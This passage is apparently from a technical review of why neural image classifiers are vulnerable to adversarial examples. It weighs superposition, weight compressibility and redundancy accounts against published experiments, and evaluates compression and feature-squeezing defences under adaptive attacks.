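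They proved that gradient flow finds a classifier that is almost as robust as possible when $p>2$, the clusters are tight, and the starting weights are small and suitably chosen. If the cluster centres have length 1, no classifier can reliably resist perturbations of length $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$, half the distance between two centres. The trained network comes close to this limit, whereas the feature-averaging network for 20 clusters fails at about $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$. In an experiment with 20 clusters, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with tanh activations and a linear classifier were all much less robust than the polynomial network. Greater depth alone didn't make the network robust, at least on this synthetic data.

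The theorems based on the KKT conditions also describe the limit of training forever. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied how quickly gradient descent approaches this limit for a network with two hidden units and two training examples. In their example, the limit is the most robust network possible. But for almost all starting weights, the gap to this limit shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the gap takes roughly the square of the number of steps.

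A theorem about the limit may therefore have little bearing on networks trained for a normal length of time. Fragility can still appear early, as it does in the setting of Li and colleagues.

Most people also don't train networks with gradient flow. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximization under the training methods Adam and Muon, and defines the margin for norms other than the Euclidean one. ReLU networks aren't smooth, and a different norm changes the KKT conditions, so the fragility theorems don't automatically carry over. None of these extensions proves anything about deep networks trained on natural images.

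### Many summed cues, but not duplicate ones

These theorems are not presented as a theory of redundancy, but the attack resembles the one on 1,000 weak measurements, since the attacker makes many small changes and the network adds them up.

In the earlier example, every input contained all 1,000 cues, so a model could ignore half of them and lose little accuracy. In clustered data, each input contains essentially one cue, the direction of its own cluster's centre. A model that ignored half the clusters in each class would have to guess on half of all inputs, so it would be right only about 75% of the time.

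The cluster directions are not spare copies of the same information, although a single one technically meets the definition of a duplicate cue. An input with no component along any of the other centres must come from the remaining cluster, so its class follows by elimination. This stops working once the model loses one direction from each class.

The number of cues also has opposite effects in the two cases. If every input contains $n$ copies of a cue and the model adds them up, the Euclidean length of a successful attack grows as $\sqrt n$. If each input contains only one of $k$ alternative cues and the model adds up all $k$ directions, the length shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that a network becomes fragile by adding up many cues when each input contains only one of them, but not the claim that it is fragile because its inputs repeat the same information.

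It supports label redundancy even less. Suppose there are ten equally common clusters, five in each class, and consider inputs exactly at the cluster centres. The hidden layer of the feature-averaging network has only two possible states, one for each class. That is 1 bit of entropy, the least that can specify the class, so its label redundancy is zero. The robust network has a different state for each cluster, or about 3.3 bits, and therefore a label redundancy of 2.3 bits. The more redundant network is the more robust one, which is the reverse of what *One Bit Matters* predicts. (This comparison is analysis, not a published result.)

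A possible defense of *One Bit Matters* is to measure redundancy against the ten cluster labels, which leaves the robust network with none. But the paper's theorem then doesn't apply to the feature-averaging network, because that network's hidden layer can't tell the clusters in a class apart and so isn't a sufficient statistic for the cluster labels.

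## Whether compression rather than redundancy causes the vulnerability

The feature-averaging network is fragile because it merges directions that a more robust network keeps apart. Since 2022, interpretability researchers have developed the related idea that networks become easy to fool when they squeeze many features into few dimensions. On this view, the weakness comes from storing information too compactly, whereas *One Bit Matters* attributes it to storing too much.

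### Superposition and interference

Suppose that a layer represents each feature $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The layer's activity $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of that feature in the current input. Later layers can read the strength of feature $j$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

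The sum on the right is interference, the error that other features add to the reading. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular.

For example, let $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$, which have an inner product of 0.6. If an input contains feature 2 at full strength and feature 1 not at all, then $h=(0.6,0.8)$, and the reading for feature 1 is 0.6 instead of 0. With two features, a two-dimensional layer could avoid this error by using perpendicular directions, but with three features some overlap is unavoidable. Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

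Superposition does little harm on ordinary data if most features are absent from any one input. Few features then interfere with each other, and a threshold can remove weak false readings. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing each change so that the errors add up.

How much this helps the attacker depends on the norm. If $N$ directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length can move one reading $\sqrt{N/m}$ times as far as it could without any overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is a factor of only 2.2. Under the maximum norm, the factor can be as high as about 21, because the attacker can change every feature by the full amount. (This calculation is analysis, not a published result.)

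*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial examples, using small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper describes the practical importance of this effect as uncertain, but suggests that superposition could also predict transfer.

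### A task with a known true class

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed an artificial task so they could check that every attack left the true class unchanged. The input consists of $k$ blocks of numbers, one for each class. Each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The true class is the one whose block has the largest sum.

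A linear network first compresses the input $x$ into $m$ dimensions and then computes a score for each class:

$$h=W_e\,x,\qquad z=W_d\,h,\qquad m<k.$$

The networks were right more than 95% of the time. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer while the same block still had the largest sum.

Let $w_c$ be the direction that the network uses to read class $c$, which is a row of $W_d$. Proposition 1 gives the perturbation of limited Euclidean length that most increases the score of class $b$ relative to class $a$:

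$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

This holds because the perturbation changes the difference between the two scores by $(w_b-w_a)^\top W_e\,\delta$, and an inner product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors are parallel.

In the trained networks, evidence for each class $c$ entered the bottleneck along roughly the direction $w_c$ that the network later used to read it. The best attack for changing the prediction from class $a$ to class $b$ therefore changes the evidence for every class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_b-w_a)$, including classes other than $a$ and $b$.

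Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have directions $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$, and an attack turns class 1 into class 2. If $w_3=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, it overlaps equally with $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If $w_3=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 for every unit by which it lowers class 1 and raises class 2. The amount of compression is the same in both cases, so the attack depends on how the network arranges its features as well as on how many it has.

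The perturbations that PGD found were close to the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is limited evidence for superposition because the predicted direction, $W_e^\top(w_b-w_a)$, is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network, so a gradient attack should find it whether or not the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also points out that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

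The control experiments are more convincing. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested. Every perturbation that changed the network's prediction also changed the true class.

Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes for two fixed widths. The table shows accuracy under attack, with the number of classes in brackets:

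| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2) | 92.0% (5) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4) | 87.2% (10) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6) | 59.0% (15) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8) | 33.5% (20) |

The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept an accuracy of 87.2%, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%. Compression can explain this difference, but the number of classes can't. Extra classes might make a network easier to fool, since the two largest sums will tend to be closer together, but here the network with more classes was harder to fool.

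In another control, they forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

### When the arrangement is shared

Two networks can store the same features on different neurons and still be vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose that the second network's directions are those of the first after a rotation or reflection $Q$, so that $W_e'=QW_e$ and $w_c'=Qw_c$ for every class. Because $Q^\top Q=I$,

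$$W_e'^\top(w_b'-w_a')=W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_b-w_a)=W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

The best attack is the same for both networks (Proposition 2), because it depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them.

To test whether this explains transfer, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tend to occur together. In the first version, all inputs were independent. In the second, the inputs for each class tended to occur together with those for one partner class. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and evidence for neighbouring classes tended to occur together. They measured transfer between pairs of networks with different random starting weights:

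| Inputs that occur together | Similarity of the learned angles | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are for six classes and the transfer rates for seven, both in two dimensions. Networks seem to arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere less. With independent inputs, many arrangements work equally well, and each network ends up with its own. With the ring, only one arrangement fits well, apart from its rotations and reflections.

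The 5% figure is a problem for the bit-eraser argument. Those networks learned the same task from the same kind of data and had the same amount of compression, but attacks rarely transferred between them. For attacks to transfer, something must also cause the networks to develop the same weaknesses, and here the cause was correlations in the data.

This is a better derivation of transfer than the one in *One Bit Matters*, because it predicts both when transfer should succeed and when it should fail. But the transfer rates come only from very small networks trained on this synthetic task. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity of the angles was still 0.80 for the ring, but only 0.25 for paired classes, hardly more than the 0.17 for independent inputs. Moderate correlations may therefore do little to make larger networks alike.

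Proposition 1 also implies that one vector should work on many inputs of the same class, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, although Stevinson and colleagues don't test this. This gives one perturbation for each pair of classes. Explaining a single perturbation for all inputs would require a further argument.

### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on small photographs, placing a bottleneck just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how far the perturbation pushed the image towards each class with the overlap between that class's direction and $w_b-w_a$. They left out the original and target classes, for which the two quantities would agree automatically. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship", as the overlaps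 predicted.

The results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were:

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation between attack and overlap | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on three other datasets, though less steeply on those with more classes. On CIFAR-100, it dropped from 0.61 to 0.34. Two other architectures showed the same pattern.

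These correlations describe what attacks look like, not what makes them possible. Some of the pattern also follows from arithmetic, since in a two-dimensional bottleneck almost any step from "truck" to "car" has to move the other scores predictably.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it suggests that interference between classes isn't the main weakness of these networks. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. By contrast, removing the bottleneck in the synthetic task had eliminated adversarial examples altogether. Stevinson and colleagues use the column to rule out a simpler explanation, that compressed networks are fragile because they have less capacity. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with clean accuracy as the bottleneck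 narrowed, but accuracy under attack was low at every width.

One could reply that the transformer's earlier layers also hold features in superposition, which widening the last layer doesn't change. This may well be true, but the experiment doesn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They suggest it may be the main cause where capacity is tight and a minor one elsewhere.

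A network can also develop a bottleneck that nobody designed. In transformers trained without a built-in bottleneck, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the layer from 29 to 6. The correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The evidence on transfer between image classifiers is indirect. Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds arranged the ten classes in similar ways, as the theory requires, but the group doesn't report transfer rates between them. When training started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, the arrangement varied randomly between runs. If shared arrangements cause transfer, attacks that rely on this layer should transfer poorly between those networks, even though they started with the same pre-trained weights.

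### Changing the amount of superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They tried to establish causation in both directions, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them.

They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was absent. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so a network can store more of them. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the kind of attack used in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under a more standard gradient attack, the trend had one clear exception, a drop in vulnerability when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

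This method changes the data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should, if anything, have hidden the effect, because an input with fewer active features can be attacked in fewer ways. The networks also don't classify anything. An "adversarial example" here is an input that the network reconstructs badly, so the experiment can't show whether the network would change its answer while the true class stayed the same.

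They then trained similar networks on adversarial examples. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. Many of these networks were also more robust than other networks with the same amount of superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters too, as in the example with three classes.

No one yet knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, not whether changing superposition affects robustness. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features at a time. The autoencoders did this more accurately for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think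 of no other explanation. But a robust network might retain less detail about each image, which would make its activity easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlapped less. That would be equally consistent with *One Bit Matters*.

Bereska and colleagues (2025), as Shi and colleagues report, got a different result with another measure. They estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads across an autoencoder's units. They found that adversarial training can increase this number when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity, but tends to reduce it when the task is complex or capacity is limited.

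*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store. The experiment used the same kind of network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. At every level of sparsity tested, adversarial training led the network to drop all 70 weak features and keep the 30 strong ones. With ordinary training, the network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

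The set-up made this result very likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack could be up to a tenth of the average input's length. At the highest level of sparsity, the perturbation could therefore be about five times as large as a weak feature at full strength. Such a feature would be hard for any network to reconstruct under attack, with or without superposition.

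### Compressible weights and universal perturbations

A network's weights can also be compressible, meaning that you can discard most of their structure without losing much accuracy. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied two forms of compressibility. In one, a few neurons in a layer have much larger weights than the rest. In the other, a few of the layer's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, are much larger than the others.

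An example shows why this might matter. Suppose a layer has 100 singular values, all equal to 1, so their squares add up to 100. If four equal singular values account for that whole total and the rest are zero, each of the four is 5. The weights are as large overall as before, but a perturbation along any of those four directions now grows fivefold.

Barsbey and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a layer with $h$ units and $k$ dominant singular values. The most that the layer can stretch any input is its largest singular value, $\|W\|_2$, and

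$$\|W\|_2\le\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F.$$

$\|W\|_F$ is the overall size of the weights, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the total outside the dominant singular values, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the dominant ones are. With the overall size fixed, the bound grows as $k$ decreases.

Multiplying such bounds for every layer gives a limit $\hat L$ on how far the whole network can stretch a perturbation. A correction reduces this limit when the strong directions of one layer don't line up with those of the next. For two classes and the logistic loss, with $C$ the weights of the final layer, the average loss under attacks of length $\delta$ satisfies

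$$F^{\mathrm{adv}}(\delta)\le F+\delta\,\hat L\,\|C\|_2,$$

where $F$ is the average loss on unaltered inputs.

This is an upper bound on the damage, so a larger value doesn't prove that attacks do more harm. The bound can also be loose, as in the example with four singular values, where it is 25 for the layer although the true maximum is 5. But Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower bounds with similar implications. In networks with two hidden layers, the upper bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between ordinary loss and loss under attack.

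Their experiments support this. In a small network trained on MNIST, they penalised the sum of the singular values while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. As the weights became more compressible, accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant directions. Compressible convolutional networks and transformers were also easier to fool. Adversarial training raised robustness but did not remove the difference.

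In the most relevant experiment, Barsbey and colleagues compared two changes to a network's weights. In one set of networks, they concentrated the weights in fewer neurons without changing the weights' overall size. In the other, they made all the weights larger without concentrating them. Both changes made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but only concentration made them more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

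They had predicted this from the theory. A dominant direction is a property of the weights, so an attacker can use it on any image. Larger weights amplify every direction without giving different images a particular direction in common. The converse also held. Training on universal perturbations made the dominant neurons more equal than training on ordinary adversarial examples did.

The shared directions carry most of the signal in these networks, so they are hard to call redundant. This agrees with Jetley and colleagues' finding and with the geometric argument that more succinct features can make universal perturbations easier to find.

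Compressibility and superposition are different properties. A layer can have a few dominant directions even if it stores few features, and features can overlap in a layer that stretches all directions equally. They occur together when compression leaves a layer with fewer usable directions than it has features to store. The two research groups aren't independent, since Barsbey and Birdal co-wrote both papers. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier work found sparse networks to be more robust. They cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that moderate sparsity can help but too much does harm.

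### Deep, narrow networks

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu et al., 2022) found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size. This is one objection to the superposition account. If narrow layers have to pack their features more tightly, and tight packing makes networks easy to fool, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust.

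They adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks. To compare shapes, they held computation fixed and varied how much of it went into depth rather than width. They measured depth's share as the number of blocks divided by the sum of the number of blocks and the widening factors, which set how many channels each stage has. Robustness rose until this share reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. The most robust networks also had relatively few channels in their last stage, close to where the network computes its class scores.

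A defender of the superposition account can reply that the total number of neurons matters more than the width of any one layer. A deep network and a wide one that learn the same features with the same number of neurons might have about the same amount of superposition. This only partly answers the objection, because a narrow layer that has to pass on the same information as a wide one must still hold more of it per neuron. A deep network could avoid this by representing different features at different depths, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure what the layers represent.

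One limit of this objection is that all the networks had adversarial training, which seems to change how much superposition a network has. Even the narrow ones had far more channels than CIFAR-10 has classes, so they may not have been short of dimensions. Robustness fell beyond 0.7, as one would expect if layers eventually became too narrow, although very deep networks might also just be harder to train. *Robust Principles* (2023) adds that Huang and colleagues fixed their ratio only for three-stage networks, which left open how to extend it to the four-stage networks common on ImageNet.

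The experiment is therefore evidence against the simple rule that narrower networks are more fragile. It is weaker evidence about superposition, which depends on the number of features as well as the number of dimensions.

### Surplus information and scarce dimensions

The two accounts appear to lead to opposite advice, either to discard whatever the label doesn't require or to avoid squeezing features together. The network without a bottleneck in the synthetic task is a useful test because it keeps much more information than the label requires. For illustration, suppose there are seven classes and the middle layer records the evidence for each as one of ten equally likely levels, independently of the others. This takes about 23 bits, while the label takes at most 2.8 and a layer with only two such numbers holds at most 6.6. The network without a bottleneck kept more surplus information and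 resisted all 1,000 attacks, while the compressed networks were vulnerable.

This result doesn't refute the theorem in *One Bit Matters*, which makes redundancy a necessary but not a sufficient condition. The theorem also doesn't cover the compressed networks, because a bottleneck loses some information about the label. But the result counts against the paper's broader prediction that models with more succinct features are more robust. In this task, the surplus information is mainly about how strong the evidence is for each class. A network that blurs this information before comparing the classes will make mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

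However, the test can't show whether discarding irrelevant inputs would make a network more robust, because every input in the task is evidence for some class.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if discarding irrelevant input and packing needed features together are different operations. For example, a layer with four dimensions might receive an input with four needed features and four irrelevant ones. If the network discards the irrelevant features, each needed feature can have its own perpendicular direction. If it keeps all eight, some must overlap, and an attacker can use the irrelevant features to disturb the needed ones. If it discards the irrelevant features but packs the needed ones into two dimensions, they overlap again. Label redundancy falls whenever the network discards the irrelevant features, but the needed features avoid interference only if they also keep perpendicular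 directions.

On this reading, surplus information does harm when it competes for scarce dimensions. This fits the finding by Bereska and colleagues that adversarial training reduced the number of features mainly when capacity was limited.

The reconciliation doesn't fully justify the advice to remove redundancy, because the features that adversarial training removes can be relevant. Elimadi's network had to reconstruct all 100 features, so dropping 70 of them made it worse at its task. The non-robust features of image classifiers are relevant too.

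A shortage of dimensions doesn't fully explain the vulnerability, because training can compress a network more than its size requires. The feature-averaging network has enough hidden units to keep its clusters apart, but training merges them anyway. Adding dimensions therefore won't necessarily make a network less vulnerable.

Redundancy may still play a part in transfer. In the synthetic task, networks were vulnerable with all three kinds of data, but attacks transferred reliably only when the inputs were strongly correlated. Correlated inputs are redundant in the sense that one helps predict another, although this isn't label redundancy. Compression could therefore make each network vulnerable, while redundancy in the data makes different networks vulnerable to the same attacks. Testing this would require separately varying the number of irrelevant inputs, the correlations between inputs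 and the width of the layer, which none of these experiments did.

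## Whether the theory improves experiments and defences

Wang and colleagues wanted their theory to change how people design machine-learning experiments, and objected that earlier explanations offered no practical guidance. They added measurements and practical advice to their theorem that adversarial examples require redundancy. These additions should be tested separately from the theorem, because a defence can work even if the argument for it fails. But most of the advice has done badly against attackers who know about the defence, and the measurements are also consistent with several other explanations.

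### The 2018 measurements

Wang and colleagues first compared how many parameters a network needs to memorize ordinary and adversarial images. They built an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 64 units and fixed randomly chosen weights at zero. They searched for the smallest number of remaining weights that let the network fit its training images to a given accuracy. Adversarial images always required more weights than ordinary ones.

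This agrees with their prediction that adversarial images contain more irrelevant bits for a learner to erase. But Ilyas and colleagues found in their relabelling experiment that perturbations contain cues for the wrong class, which suggests another explanation. A network must override those cues to learn that a perturbed 3 is still a 3, and that could take more weights even if the perturbed image held no more information than the original.

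The second measurement was the complexity of the images themselves, estimated in bits of entropy and in bytes after lossy compression. Two of the three attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model.

| Images | MNIST entropy | MNIST compressed size | CIFAR-10 entropy | CIFAR-10 compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.741 | 431.40 | 9.595 | 741.36 |
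| FGSM | 2.488 | 503.54 | 9.937 | 872.40 |
| DeepFool | 4.844 | 510.41 | 9.675 | 743.02 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.094 | 437.27 | 9.621 | 741.56 |

Every attack raised every measure, but on CIFAR-10 the Carlini–Wagner attack added only 0.026 bits (0.3%) and a fifth of a byte. The increases on MNIST may be large because the entropy estimates seem to depend on how often each pixel value occurs, and the background of an MNIST digit is uniformly black, so almost any change to it adds new values. FGSM may have raised the entropy less than the other two attacks because it changes pixels by a fixed amount, which adds few new values, while they change pixels by many different amounts.

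The entropy in the theorem describes how a model's features vary across the whole data distribution, whereas the measured entropy is calculated from a count of the pixel values in an image. Rearranging a photograph's pixels at random would leave that count unchanged. According to the abstract, adversarial examples add just enough redundancy to overflow a model, but none of the measurements includes a threshold at which overflow begins.

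Wang and colleagues found similar increases in text. In film reviews, the average number of bits per character rose from 4.556 to between 4.632 and 4.701, depending on the attack. They measured only the words each attack replaced, so the increase might just mean that the substitutes were rarer.

The third measurement is the most relevant to the theorem because it concerns a model's features. The group trained convolutional networks with different proportions of adversarial examples and estimated the entropy of the last convolutional layer. This entropy fell as accuracy on adversarial examples increased, for all three attacks and on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

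This matches their prediction, but it doesn't show that lower entropy made the networks robust. Adversarial training could cause both the lower entropy and the robustness, for example by making a network drop weak features that are relevant to its task, as in Elimadi's experiment. The group also measured entropy only on adversarial examples that fooled the network. Fewer images fool a robust network, and they are probably different ones, so the comparison mixes changes in the network with changes in the images. Measuring every network on the same clean images would have avoided this.

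Complexity alone also can't explain why a perturbation works, since random noise adds complexity too but does far less harm. No perturbation was tested on a second model or image, so the tests provide no evidence about transferability or universality.

### Three recommendations

The general advice in *One Bit Matters* is to reduce redundancy. It takes three more specific forms:

- Compress the inputs more and more while measuring accuracy, and stop at the strongest compression that costs little accuracy. The paper expects a model to be least vulnerable at this point.
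- Reconsider hand-built features. Engineers used to choose features themselves, which removed much of the surplus before a model saw the data. The paper suggests that the move away from this practice explains why researchers discovered adversarial examples when they did.
- Estimate the complexity of each input, for instance by compressing it, and use the result to screen for attacks.

For the first item, the group checked that moderate JPEG compression did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but reported no test of whether it stops an attack. The paper presents the second more as an explanation and a last resort than as a plan.

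### Compression when the attacker does not expect it

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) had already tried something close to the first recommendation in *Feature Squeezing*. They reduced the number of bits that encode each colour, or replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They gave similar reasoning in a 2018 conference poster on the same work, also titled *Feature Squeezing*, where they called irrelevant features "the root cause of adversarial examples". Qi had also co-written the 2016 framework in which one unnecessary feature destroys robustness.

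They first assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. The table shows accuracy in per cent on ordinary images and, averaged over nine to eleven attacks, on adversarial ones:

| Filter | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84 | 2.27 | 69.70 | 2.78 |
| 5 bits per colour | 94.55 | 20.55 | 69.40 | 30.56 |
| 4 bits per colour | 93.11 | 44.82 | 68.00 | 52.11 |
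| Median of 2×2 pixels | 89.29 | 77.27 | 65.40 | 68.11 |

Compression helps here, but the stopping rule in *One Bit Matters* doesn't give the most robust setting. Most attacks still succeed at five bits, even though accuracy has barely fallen. The median filter protects much better but lowers ordinary accuracy by four to six percentage points, so it must also remove information that the network uses. Stronger filtering doesn't always help, since on ImageNet a 3×3 median filter lowered ordinary accuracy to 62.10% and was slightly worse against attacks than the 2×2 filter.

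The MNIST results show that how well a filter protects a model depends on which information it removes. Reducing the digits to pure black and white lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack from 13.00% to 62.70%. But it gave no protection against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, because rounding each pixel to black or white undoes small changes but keeps large ones.

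Xu and colleagues recommended using the filters for detection. Their detector runs the network on an image with and without filtering, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. It caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and wrongly flagged 4 to 8% of ordinary images. It missed most FGSM examples on the two colour datasets, possibly because FGSM makes larger changes than the newer attacks.

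### Compression when the attacker adapts

A filter can also create new ways to attack. Xu and colleagues describe an image in which every pixel has a brightness of either 0.49 or 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1. It looks uniformly grey, but reducing it to one bit per pixel enlarges the difference of 0.02 to 1 and produces whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested feature squeezing against an attacker who knows about it. At the settings that Xu and colleagues recommended, they found a successful perturbation for every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average Euclidean lengths were:

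| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer bits (one for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3×3 for MNIST, 2×2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector that combines both kinds of filter | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Reducing the number of bits made attacks harder but didn't prevent them. Median filtering didn't help, and a 5×5 median filter on MNIST even reduced the perturbation length an attack needed to 0.612. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector should be at least about as hard to fool as the three-bit filter alone, but smaller perturbations fooled it. The search against the three-bit filter therefore probably missed some smaller perturbations, in which case 0.945 overstates the protection.

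Xu and colleagues later repeated this attack on a newer version of their detector, with a much stricter alarm threshold and a different MNIST network. It succeeded on 68% of images. When they also limited the change to each pixel to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. But they imposed this limit by clipping perturbations that the attack had made without it, and an attack designed for the limit might do better. They also tried varying the filter at random, which lowered the success rate without the pixel limit from 68% to 17%. That rate rose to 46.5% when the attack took several versions of the filter into account.

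*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) showed that stronger versions of existing attacks could get past the feature-squeezing detector with very little visible distortion to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

Early tests of compression as a defence were often misleading because rounding makes the output constant over small ranges of the input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack then fails because it has no direction to follow, even if a small successful perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) proposed getting round it by running the real defence to get the model's answer, but computing the gradient through a smooth substitute.

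Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, applied this and other adaptive attacks to compression defences on ImageNet. They passed images through JPEG or a neural network trained for compression before a ResNet-50 classified them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The last column shows the most effective attack for each defence.

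| Compression | Ordinary images | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 5.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC (a more realistic version of Hyperprior) | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 34.5 |

With JPEG, the kind of compression that Wang and colleagues tested for harmlessness, a model loses almost no accuracy to an attacker unaware of the defence, but nearly all of it to one who adapts. Hyperprior shows how misleading masked gradients can be. Its accuracy didn't fall at all under an attack that used its true gradients, and replacing those gradients with random numbers made little difference. When the attack used a smooth substitute instead, accuracy fell to 1%.

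Some compression methods did keep part of their robustness. High-realism methods fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the original. Räber and colleagues argue that this keeps the image similar to those the classifier learned from and obscures the perturbation. Stronger attacks reduced accuracy at both high and low realism, but high realism kept its advantage. After 400 attack steps, accuracy with CRDR was 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism.

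This gives only limited support to the advice to compress. The methods are deterministic, so the detail they invent adds no entropy. A theory based on entropy therefore gives no reason to prefer a realistic reconstruction to a crude one from the same compressed data. Too much distortion also removes information the classifier needs. Adding realistic compression to eleven classifiers that were already robust reduced the accuracy of all eleven.

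### Screening inputs by complexity

Screening relies on a difference in complexity between ordinary and adversarial images. This difference has to be large compared with the variation among ordinary images, since a photograph of a forest, for example, is more complex than one of a clear sky. Wang and colleagues don't report that variation. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the average difference is a fifth of a byte, which is almost certainly too small to distinguish from the variation among ordinary images.

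*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, describes a detector by Liang and colleagues that smooths each image by an amount based on its entropy. The detector raises an alarm if smoothing changes the predicted class. High complexity alone doesn't trigger the alarm, so the method is closer to feature squeezing than to the screening in *One Bit Matters*.

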